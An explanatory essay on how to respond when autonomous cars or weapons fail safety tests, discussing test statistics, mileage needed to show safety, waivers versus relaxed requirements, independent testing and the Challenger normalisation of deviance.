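# Should safety requirements for autonomous systems be relaxed when tests fail? Repair, conditional fielding and the costs of delay

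## Safety requirements, tests and what a failed test can mean

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions in its surroundings without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis and weapons that find and attack targets without an operator picking each one. Before a machine like this enters service, a regulator, an army or the manufacturer normally tests it against a set of safety requirements, and sometimes it fails. Those responsible can then fix the machine, narrow its use, change the requirement, use the machine anyway or abandon it. People disagree about which they should do, partly because delay can also lead to deaths. A car that brakes badly can kill people, but if a car that brakes better than human drivers is delayed for a year, people can die in crashes it would have prevented.

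A safety requirement is a condition that a system must satisfy before anyone uses it, either a level of performance or the absence of a forbidden behaviour. Its threshold is the lowest measured value at which the requirement counts as met. "The car must stop for pedestrians" is hard to test until it has a threshold, such as stopping for a person in at least 999 of 1,000 trials. A failed test is a valid or apparently valid test in which the system did not reach the threshold.

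### Where requirements and thresholds come from

Many safety requirements come from hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways the system could hurt somebody (a car doesn't detect a pedestrian, or detects her but brakes too late), judge how likely and severe each is, and write a requirement to guard against it. In their thesis on robot submarines, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) want the US Navy to derive its prohibitions this way, from operational hazards and policy limits, and to link each one to the part of the design and the test that cover it.

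Other requirements come from the system's intended use. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a report by outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, describes the usual process. Planners write a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, where and for what. Engineers then break that concept down into requirements for the whole system and a detailed design for its parts. A mistake in the concept therefore carries over into the requirements and the design.

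A requirement can also compare the system with a human operator. The rules for automated driving that the United Nations adopted in June 2026 require a driverless car to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The January draft used the phrase "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. That is a stricter standard than the average driver, because averages taken from crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also recommends human baselines for military machines, but notes that a relevant human standard may not exist.

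The UN draft sets no single pass mark, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley. The manufacturer must instead present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough to sell. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Someone still has to choose the thresholds used in the safety case.

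Suppose a company expects its fleet to meet a person stepping into the road 10,000 times a year. If the regulator will tolerate ten missed stops a year, the threshold is one failure in 1,000. If it will tolerate only one, the threshold is one in 10,000, and the company needs far more trials to show that its cars meet it. The threshold therefore depends on an estimate of how often cars will meet such a person and a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and either can be wrong. The Department of Defense advises its programmes to require the minimum capability needed and to leave some flexibility for changes and undocumented failure modes. The advice about the minimum matters a good deal after a failed test, because if planners set the threshold much stricter than safety requires, missing it is weaker evidence of danger.

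### Developer tests and operational tests

A developer's test checks a system or component against its specification. An operational test checks whether the system does its job when typical users operate it under realistic conditions. The Defense Science Board matches these tests to two older engineering terms, verification (the system meets its requirements) and validation (it performs as intended). A car can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. For example, it might stop for a test dummy every time on a dry track, with engineers cleaning its sensors every morning, but fail to stop in November, when ordinary depot staff are running it and the sensors are dirty.

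The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed initial operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's test office, must approve the test plan in writing. After the testing, the Director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Both judgements matter because a good result from an inadequate test is weak evidence that the weapon works. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except in jobs they would also do when the system deploys in combat. An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count as operational testing.

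Congress and the Pentagon introduced this independence because the earlier arrangement had worked badly. According to the National Academies, test agencies were often subordinate to the organisations developing the weapons and almost never reported results directly to decision makers. In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to report operational test results to it, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to assign operational testing to field commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users.

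Under the UN rules for cars, by contrast, manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and must keep monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News reports that they must also run audited safety management systems and use simulation tools that meet credibility criteria. Road tests provide the realism of an operational test, but they are run by the manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders check mainly through audits and reports.

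### Why autonomy makes requirements harder to write

In theory, a good set of requirements would let one team build an acceptable system and another test it, using only the requirements. The Department of Defense acknowledges that this often isn't possible for autonomous behaviour, and gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without touching anything else on the bench. The requirement "the arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool". A list of objects to avoid cannot include everything that might turn up on the bench. Requiring only that the arm behave sensibly is too vague to guide the design or to test against.

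Safety requirements are hard to write and test for an autonomous system in open surroundings, because it has to choose its actions in situations that nobody could describe when the requirements were written. Whether an action is right depends on the situation. Braking hard is right when a child is in the road, for example, but dangerous when the obstacle is a plastic bag on a motorway and a lorry is close behind. Instructions to people leave most of this unsaid because people fill in the gaps, but a machine's designer and tester have to make every such assumption explicit.

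One answer is to specify what the system must never do, rather than try to list all the right behaviour. Fasano and Silva call these negative requirements. Their examples include forbidden types of target, manoeuvres too close to sensitive infrastructure, entry into certain areas without authorisation, and conditions under which the vehicle must abandon its mission. They think such limits matter most under water, where communication is slow or absent and no operator can step in. They also propose a separate software component that would enforce the limits regardless of what the mission software commanded. The argument is sensible, but the thesis is conceptual, and they did not build the component or test it on a vehicle.

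A car that never leaves the garage satisfies every prohibition, so prohibitions only make sense alongside requirements to do something useful. They are also hard to test because, as the Department of Defense observes, proving a system safe means proving that hazards do not exist, which is much harder than proving that something does. However many runs a system completes without a violation, a later run could still produce one, and one is enough to fail the requirement. In practice, testers often replace "never" with a rate, so that "the car must never hit a person who steps into the road" becomes "the car may fail to stop in no more than 1 of 1,000 trials".

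### Four readings of one failed test

Suppose a company tests its driverless car against that last requirement. On a closed track, a dummy steps out from between parked vehicles 1,000 times, and the car fails to stop three times.

Most people will conclude that the car is deficient. Perhaps its software loses track of a figure in dark clothing at dusk, and all three failures happened at dusk. If the recordings show a common cause that would also be present on a real street, that conclusion is very hard to avoid.

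But the test may have been faulty. The dummy may reflect radar differently from a human body, or the mechanism that pushes it into the road may have fired too late for any car to stop. Engineers can check for these faults by inspecting the equipment and the timing records, without resolving any questions about the car.

A failed test can also mean that the requirement was wrong. If the car steered smoothly around the dummy in all three cases and touched nothing, it broke the rule that it must stop, but nobody would have been hurt. The Department of Defense warns about such rules, saying that people who write requirements tend to assume a machine should do a task as a human would, when they should state what it has to achieve. A requirement can also be too lenient. If the fleet will meet people in the road far more often than the company estimated, one failure in 1,000 was already too many.

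The remaining possibility is that the car failed the test by chance. A car with a long-run failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still fail three or more times in about one of every twelve batches of 1,000 trials.

The number of failures isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, and more than one can apply. One failure may come from a late trigger and the other two from a real defect. Telling them apart takes recordings, an inspection of the track, a second look at the hazard analysis and often more trials. It also takes some suspicion, because only a deficient car obliges the company to change the car, and a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to look for a fault in the dummy first.

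### Five responses

Repair means changing the system to remove the cause of the failure, then testing it again. The definition includes the new test because fixing one fault can introduce another. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires further testing of changes made after initial operational testing, to keep updates that degrade a critical safety feature from being fielded.

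Restriction leaves the system and the requirement unchanged but narrows the operating domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds, places or missions for which the system is approved. The Department of Defense describes a version of this called task-based certification. A system is approved for each task only after it has been shown to perform that task, much as a trainee pilot is.

Relaxation lowers the requirement or its threshold so that a system that failed now passes. A waiver permits the use of a system that does not meet a requirement, without changing the requirement. Cancellation ends the project.

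| If the evidence favours this reading | Response that fits | Response that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The car is deficient | Repair; restriction, if the failures cluster in conditions that the company can avoid; cancellation, if no affordable repair exists | Relaxation, which leaves the defect in the car |
| The test was faulty | None of the five: correct the test and run it again | Repair, which alters the car on the strength of bad data |
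| The requirement was wrong | Relaxation, if the rule asked for more than safety needs; a stricter rule, if it asked for less | A waiver, which leaves the wrong rule in force for the next car |
| The result was chance | None of the five yet: run more trials, in a number fixed beforehand | Relaxation, which fits the rule to a fluke |

A waiver suits a case in which everyone accepts that the car falls short, but someone with the authority to grant one decides that the need for the car outweighs the remaining risk. It is not a finding about the test.

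Waivers are easily confused with relaxation because both let a system that failed go into use, but a waiver leaves the rule unchanged. If the regulator relaxes the rule to allow three failures in 1,000, this car passes, every later car faces the easier rule, and the tolerated number of missed stops rises from ten a year to thirty on the fleet estimate above. With a waiver, the regulator might permit twenty of these cars to run for six months. The cars still count as failing, a named official has signed the decision, and the next manufacturer must still reach 999 in 1,000.

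U.S. law on operational testing includes a waiver clause, though it concerns impartiality rather than safety. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may not hire a contractor to advise on testing a system that the contractor helped to develop, produce or test. The Director may waive this ban after determining in writing that sufficient safeguards protect the contractor's impartiality, and the Pentagon's Inspector General reviews every such waiver. If Congress deleted the ban, it would be relaxing the requirement, and the Director could hire such contractors without justifying each case.

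A waiver with limits attached can also be mistaken for a restriction. It is a restriction only if the car meets the requirement within those limits. If all three failures happened after dark, and there were enough daylight trials to show that the car meets the requirement in daylight, a daylight-only approval satisfies the rule. If the failures were spread across all conditions, limiting the company to twenty cars means fewer people will encounter one, but it doesn't reduce the risk to those who do.

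## When an autonomous system counts as under-tested

Suppose a second company runs the same stopping test on its own car, but only 100 times, and the car stops every time. This is much weaker evidence of safety than the first company's three failures in 1,000, even though the observed failure rate is lower. A car that fails to stop 2% of the time, twenty times the permitted rate, would still pass all 100 trials about 13% of the time. The same car would have about three chances in a million of failing three or fewer of 1,000 trials.

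A system is under-tested when its tests, passed or not, are too few or too unrealistic to support the safety claimed for it, as with the second car. Whether a system is under-tested therefore depends on the claim. A hundred trials without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a car stops at least 97% of the time, but far too few to show that it stops 99.9% of the time. The first car failed its test and was also under-tested, because 1,000 trials were too few for the requirement.

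### What 1,000 trials can show

The first company might put its three failures down to bad luck, since a car exactly at the limit would do that badly about 8% of the time. But the car could also be much worse than its result suggests. Testers usually express this as a 95% upper bound, the failure rate at which a car would do this well or better only 5% of the time. If p is the chance of a failure in one trial, the chance of three failures or fewer in 1,000 is

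(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1,000 p(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ + 499,500 p²(1 − p)⁹⁹⁸ + 166,167,000 p³(1 − p)⁹⁹⁷

This equals 5% when p is about 0.77%. So the test can't rule out a car that misses nearly eight people in every 1,000.

Suppose the company asks the regulator to lower the threshold to 99.7%, the rate its car achieved. The test doesn't support the claim that the car meets this threshold either. A car that fails 0.5% of the time, which is too often even for the new threshold, would do at least as well as this one in about a quarter of batches. With three failures, the company would need about 2,600 trials to support 99.7%, and about 7,750 to support the original 99.9%. It would have to set the number of trials beforehand, because a company that keeps testing until the figures look good gives a bad car many chances to pass.

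The planned test was too short to reliably distinguish cars that meet the failure limit from cars that don't. It allowed one failure, so a car that fails twice as often as permitted would pass about 41% of the time, and a car exactly at the limit would fail the test about 26% of the time.

### The rule of three and road deaths

The arithmetic is simpler when there are no failures at all. If each trial is independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

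n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

For road deaths, the number of test miles needed is very large because human drivers cause so few deaths per mile. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, starts from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a single death.

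Kalra and Paddock then asked two harder questions about fleets that have some fatal crashes: how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to have an 80% chance of showing that it is 20% safer than human drivers, if it is. They repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes.

| What the driving must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
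|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring a rate that precisely requires data on about 96 deaths, which is roughly how many the 8.8 billion miles would involve. A smaller advantage is even harder to detect, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

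These figures treat the human death rate as known and fixed, but it changes. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it rose from 1.11 to 1.37 per 100 million miles around the start of the pandemic. At the higher rate, a fleet would need about 219 million death-free miles, which is less evidence than at the lower rate only because people were driving worse.

### How fleet mileage compares now

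When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of that project, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the total at 271.3 million, with about 50 million more each quarter. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

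But those miles included a death. According to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison can't simply leave this one out. With one death, the distance required rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At 200 million miles a year, it would need over 40 more years to reach 8.8 billion.

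For injuries, by contrast, Waymo's mileage exceeds every figure in the table. The same fleet can therefore be well tested for a claim about injuries but under-tested for one about deaths.

Even for injuries, the total combines cities with very different mileages. By March 2026, Waymo had driven 80.6 million miles in Phoenix but only 5.4 million in Atlanta. If Atlanta were the only evidence and nobody had died there, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 56 deaths per 100 million miles, some fifty times the human rate. Using the Phoenix miles as evidence about Atlanta assumes that the two cities are about equally dangerous for the car. Adding other companies' mileage helps even less. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) roughly estimates that all autonomous cars in the United States had driven 300 million miles by December 2025, but those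 cars run different software.

A regulator deciding whether a new driverless car may start carrying passengers won't have hundreds of millions of miles of driving data. Waymo drove almost all of its miles after it had put driverless cars on public roads. It calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and says that it assesses readiness by other methods.

### Counting less severe events

Counting something more common than deaths would reduce the number of miles needed. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a system safety mailing list soon after RAND published its figures, Peter Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes. He argued that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that self-driving cars will still have them. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

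This works if the share of crashes that kill someone stays about the same, but autonomy might change that share. Suppose a driverless car has half as many crashes as a human driver because it never bumps into the car ahead in a queue, but each crash is three times as likely to kill because the remaining ones involve pedestrians it failed to detect. The driverless car would then cause 50% more deaths than the human driver.

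Minor events are also badly recorded. Drivers don't report many small collisions, and Kalra and Paddock suggest that the true human crash rate may be 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported rate. A driverless car that logs every contact would therefore look worse than it is when compared with the reported human rate. Insurance claims avoid some of this problem because insurers have a financial reason to track claims against both kinds of driver. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a comparison of claims found statistically significant differences between Waymo and human drivers after 25.3 million miles, less than a tenth of the distance a death-free demonstration would require.

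Near misses are more common still. Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018), in *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles*, counted an event as risky when another road user was within ten feet and getting closer. Their method chose each new route and time of day by how much it would teach the testers and how dangerous it seemed. It reached the desired accuracy in 100 test drives, compared with 564 for drives chosen at random. But they calculated these figures from records of ordinary driving and assumed that an autonomous car would do at least as well. They also warn that selective testing can produce "local confidence", meaning confidence about the places tested that doesn't carry over to the rest.

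### Scenario tests and simulated traffic

Testers can also create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one of the most detailed attempts, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. It describes an assessment in two parts, both of which treat the car's software as a black box.

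The first part resembles a driving test with 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in ahead or a person crossing the road. For the cut-in, the team took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and graded the possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out the trivial and impossible cases and sampled the hard ones most densely. The car attempts each case three times, and a single collision fails the whole scenario.

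A clean result supports a claim of 95% confidence only if we assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. If the 36 cases in the cut-in scenario were counted as ordinary independent trials, they would give an upper bound of about 8% on the failure rate. The assumption is reasonable for brakes or tyres, whose performance usually changes gradually, but more doubtful for learned software. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018), a paper on weapons by two researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, lists several conditions that autonomous systems generally won't all meet, including smooth performance between tested points.

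The second part puts the car in simulated traffic and estimates how often it crashes. Crashes would be rare in ordinary simulated traffic, as they are in real traffic, so the simulator makes dangerous manoeuvres by nearby vehicles more common and gives each resulting crash less weight. If a driver would make a particular dangerous turn once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulator makes it happen once in ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, gives the right average for ordinary simulated traffic, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely that traffic matches real traffic.

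The team checked this by comparing simulated human drivers with crash records from Michigan. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times. The team had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors until the crashes matched the records, so the close match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The comparison is also of little use for judging hazards that the model doesn't contain, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

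*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system that passed six of the 14 scenarios. Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases without a crosswalk and in none of the cases with one. Over about 3,500 simulated laps, its estimated crash rate was one every 330 miles or so, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also uncovered a fault that nobody had thought to look for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

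Autoware plainly failed, and it didn't take hundreds of millions of miles to establish that. A bad system can usually be identified quickly, but it can take years to distinguish a system about as safe as a human driver from one that is slightly worse. The ratio of 1,000 is rough because the simulator also counts impacts below 5 miles per hour, many of which human drivers would never report, but no plausible correction would make Autoware look safe.

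The test might even have been too easy. The team bypassed Autoware's perception software and supplied Autoware with the exact position of every other road user, so the results reflect only its decisions. A car that had to detect the pedestrian with its own sensors could do worse.

The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software on a track, where the car relied on its own sensors. It passed all ten cases, five with a left-turning vehicle and five with a child-sized dummy crossing the road. Liu and colleagues rightly present this as a demonstration that the method works on a real car. Ten independent passes would still leave a 95% upper confidence bound of about 26% on the failure rate.

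### Using earlier evidence

Unlike these calculations, Bayesian methods take account of what engineers knew about the car before it reached the road. An assessor starts with a probability that the car is safe, based on its design and earlier tests, and updates it as the miles accumulate. The danger is that the final estimate can depend mostly on the starting probability, especially when there are no deaths in the road test.

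In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) tried to limit this danger. Their assessor only has to say how confident she is that the car meets an engineering goal, such as a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with her answer. When there are no deaths, it puts all of her remaining doubt on cars slightly more dangerous than human drivers, which are the hardest unsafe cars to detect.

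Suppose she is 90% confident that the car meets the goal, so her odds are 9 to 1. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, she needs odds of 19 to 1. Her odds must therefore roughly double, which takes about 69 million death-free miles instead of 275 million. If she starts with only 10% confidence, her odds must rise 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

She needs fewer test miles almost entirely because of what she believed at the start. A car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the road test alone hardly distinguishes it from a much safer car. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial 90% confidence on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, on failure-free simulation, and on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. This is sensible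 for a backup brake, but few systems comparable to the learned software that does most of the driving have a long record, and a company that wants to launch has an incentive to be confident in its own car.

Like Kalra and Paddock, the method also assumes that the chance of a death is the same in every mile and that each mile is independent of the others. This is a simplification, because driving in a city on a wet night is more dangerous than driving in a quiet suburb on a dry morning.

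Under this method, a single death raises the car's required mileage for the same claim from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. After a death, the pessimistic assumption is that a car meeting the goal would hardly ever kill anybody, so the death is strong evidence against the belief that this car meets it. A company that wants credit for its confidence before the test therefore has to accept a much longer test if a death occurs.

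### Why an update weakens the evidence

Mileage is evidence about the software that did the driving, and companies keep changing it. Suppose the first company finds that its car loses track of figures in dark clothing and retrains the network that detects people. The new network may do better at dusk but worse with cyclists. The 1,000 earlier trials are still evidence about the new car, but only to the extent that it behaves like the old one. The Michigan results have the same limitation, since the developers have changed Autoware to fix the roundabout fault.

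Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence can be lost when a new version replaces an old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has the 90% confidence described above. The new version needs no further miles if she is certain that it is no worse, about 19 million more if she is 99% sure, and about 170 million more if she is 80% sure.

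That last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that a new car with the original 90% confidence would need, because her doubts add up. Someone who is 90% sure that the old version met the goal and 80% sure that the new one is no worse may, in the worst case, be only 70% sure that the new one meets it. The update has lowered her confidence, so she needs more miles.

At its present pace, Waymo would take about five weeks to drive 19 million miles and about ten months to drive 170 million. A company that makes a major change every few months could therefore always be running somewhat under-tested software, even if its total mileage is very high. The same calculation applies when unchanged software moves to a new city.

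### Why weapons are harder

Armies can't collect nearly this much evidence. A taxi company gets millions of miles of realistic driving by carrying passengers, but a weapon gets fully realistic use only in war. Suppose an army can run only 30 realistic trial missions, and the weapon completes all of them without attacking anything it shouldn't. The 95% upper bound on the rate of wrongful attacks is still about one in ten missions.

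It is also unclear which missions an autonomous weapon should be tested on. Testers usually fly an air superiority fighter one against one, two against two, and two against four, according to Tate and Sparrow, who knew of no comparable set for autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon also has to meet more of the safety requirements itself. When an army certifies a rifle, it checks that the rifle won't explode in the soldier's face, and it relies on screening and training to stop the soldier from shooting civilians. The design of an autonomous weapon has to prevent both, and testers have to check whether it does.

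Test results are even less reliable for weapons, because an enemy can change the conditions of use. The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble those conditions. That is roughly true on the road, because other drivers aren't trying to make the car fail. A car that fails only in a pattern of light and shadow that occurs once in 1,000 encounters will fail at about that rate. An enemy who discovers the same weakness in a weapon can reproduce the pattern with paint or netting wherever the weapon operates, so the failure rate measured before the war does little to predict how often the weapon will fail in the next engagement.

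Tate and Sparrow concluded that testers should act more like the enemy. A system would count as dependable to the extent that people had tried their hardest to show that it wasn't, and had failed. This is a better aim than running the fewest trials needed to pass, but it depends on testers who are as inventive as the enemy and have enough time. It also doesn't produce a number that an official can compare with a threshold, and they acknowledged that nobody yet knew in general how much testing would be enough.

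## Why a failed test should lead to repair

Testing can rarely prove that an autonomous system is safe, but it can show that one is dangerous, as it did with Autoware. Anyone who explains away such a failure discards one of the few firm results testing produces.

In safety engineering, when a valid test shows a deficiency, the norm is that those responsible should change the system and test it again, leaving the requirement alone. The norm doesn't apply if the test was faulty, the result was chance or the requirement was mistaken. A company doesn't have to keep repairing the system indefinitely. It can cancel the project or restrict the system to conditions in which it does meet the requirement, but it may not change the requirement so that the system passes.

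In the example, the company's car failed to stop for a dummy three times in 1,000 trials, when the limit was one. The engineers have now inspected the track, run more trials and found a real defect in the software, which loses track of people in dark clothing at dusk. If the company still asked the regulator to raise the limit to three, the regulator would have several reasons to refuse.

### The hazard is still there

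Planners based the limit on how often the fleet would meet people in the road and how many missed stops they would tolerate. The test provided new information about the car, but not about how often people step into the road or what happens to those the car hits. So if the limit was right before the test, it is still right afterwards. And if the car really does fail three times in 1,000, changing the limit will not change that rate.

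This argument assumes that the requirement came from the hazard alone, which is often untrue. Planners also consider what they can afford and what engineers can build. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), a standard for managing hazards in military programmes, calls for reducing risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". The department's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes a similar allowance. It calls for weapons that minimise failures, where minimising means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. So if a failed test shows that preventing the last few missed stops would cost a billion dollars, the planners might have chosen a different limit had they known this earlier.

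The objection is right but incomplete. The reason for changing the limit would then be the cost, which would have been just as good a reason if the car had passed. The regulator can therefore ask whether anyone would have proposed this change, on these grounds, if the car had met the requirement. If not, the company is asking to be excused for failing the test.

A programme can also accept a shortfall more openly. Under the military standard, an official with the proper authority must formally accept a known risk before the programme exposes people to it. For the two highest of the four risk levels, a user representative must agree first. This is closer to a waiver than to a relaxation, because the hazard stays on record with the name of the person who accepted it.

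### How much a pass is worth

A test is useful because safe systems pass it more often than unsafe ones. Imagine 200 systems, half of them safe, and a regulator who can't tell which half. Safe systems pass the test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time. So 90 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones pass, and the regulator can be 90% confident that a system that passed is safe.

If the regulator starts excusing half of all failures, it will approve five of the ten safe systems that failed and 45 of the 90 unsafe ones.

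| Failures excused | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Chance that an approved system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Half | 95 | 55 | 63% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The public gets five more safe systems and 45 more unsafe ones. The companies that passed the test also lose, because their approval now looks the same as everyone else's. If the regulator kept the excused systems on a separate list, as it would with waivers, outsiders could still be 90% confident that any other approved system was safe, and they would know that only one in ten of the listed systems was.

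Officials who excuse failures look at the recordings and pick the systems that seem safe. But nine out of ten failed systems in this example are unsafe, so even a careful official will approve many of them. If she excuses 80% of the safe systems that failed and only 10% of the unsafe ones, she approves eight more safe systems and nine more unsafe ones, and confidence in an approved system falls to 84%. To keep it at 90%, she would have to be 81 times as likely to excuse a safe system as an unsafe one. An investigation that could do this would be far better than the original test, so the regulator should run it on every system, including those that passed.

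The problem is choosing the limit after seeing the result. This doesn't show that a strict limit is better than a lenient one. If the regulator had allowed three failures in 1,000 from the start, more of the dangerous cars would pass, but everyone would know what a pass meant. But a regulator who raises the limit to three for this car, and would have raised it to five for a car that failed five times, will approve every car, so nobody learns anything from the trials.

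### What developers come to expect

Relaxing a requirement can also affect the next developer, who decides how much to spend on safety long before any official test. Suppose careful engineering costs a company an extra $10 million and raises its chance of passing the first time from 10% to 90%, and a failure costs it $50 million in repairs and lost sales. If the company has to repair every failure, careful engineering saves it $40 million on average, four times what it costs. If the company expects the regulator to excuse half of all failures, the saving drops to $20 million, which is still twice the cost. If it expects the regulator to excuse more than three-quarters of them, careful engineering costs more than it saves.

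With these invented figures, an occasional relaxation changes nothing. The effect is more gradual when a company chooses among dozens of safety measures, because a few more of them become unprofitable each time the expected cost of failing falls.

Companies have other reasons to build safe machines, including the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. These reasons are probably stronger for carmakers than for weapons makers, because a car goes into daily use while a weapon may spend years in storage before anyone discovers that it doesn't work. A strict rule can also create bad incentives, because a developer who knows that every failure will mean a year's delay may avoid difficult tests or lobby for a low threshold before testing starts.

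That is a good reason to have somebody else run the tests. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the last two directors of the Pentagon's test office, write in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that independent operational testing has repeatedly exposed critical flaws that others missed, even when a demonstration or a contractor's report made the weapon look ready. They don't name any of these weapons, and they were defending their old office after the Secretary of Defense had ordered an 80% cut in its resources. Still, contractors are probably less keen to find faults in their own products than independent testers are.

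Schmidt and Guertin also argue that less testing can slow the adoption of new weapons, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. If they are right, a developer gains less from an easy pass than it might expect. But commanders will hesitate for this reason only if they know that the pass was easy, which is another reason to record a failure as a failure.

### Challenger and the drift of standards

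A standard can also fall a long way without anyone deciding to abandon it. Each time officials accept a failure, that result becomes the baseline for the next decision. If a regulator allows each new car 50% more failures than the last one, six decisions raise the limit more than elevenfold, although no single step looks dramatic. Safety researchers often call this pattern the normalisation of deviance.

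The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report, describes how NASA had come to accept the danger.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's boosters. The designers hadn't meant them to erode, but on earlier flights hot gas had eaten into some of them or leaked past. The shuttle returned safely each time, and officials took this as evidence that the next flight would be safe too. When they considered whether Challenger could fly, they noted that the erosion on one earlier flight had reached only a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to the depth of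 a full radius, so they concluded that they had a safety factor of three.

Feynman thought this was a strange use of the term "safety factor". If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built to carry, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Officials also relied on a mathematical model of the erosion, but the data behind it were so scattered that erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising. Nobody understood why some rings eroded more than others, so nobody could say how bad the next case would be.

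Safe returns were weak evidence of safety in any case. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident without losing a crew, but a shuttle with a one in 100 chance of disaster on each flight would do that about 79% of the time. The record therefore did little to show whether the risk was roughly one in 100, as some engineers estimated, or one in 100,000, as managers did.

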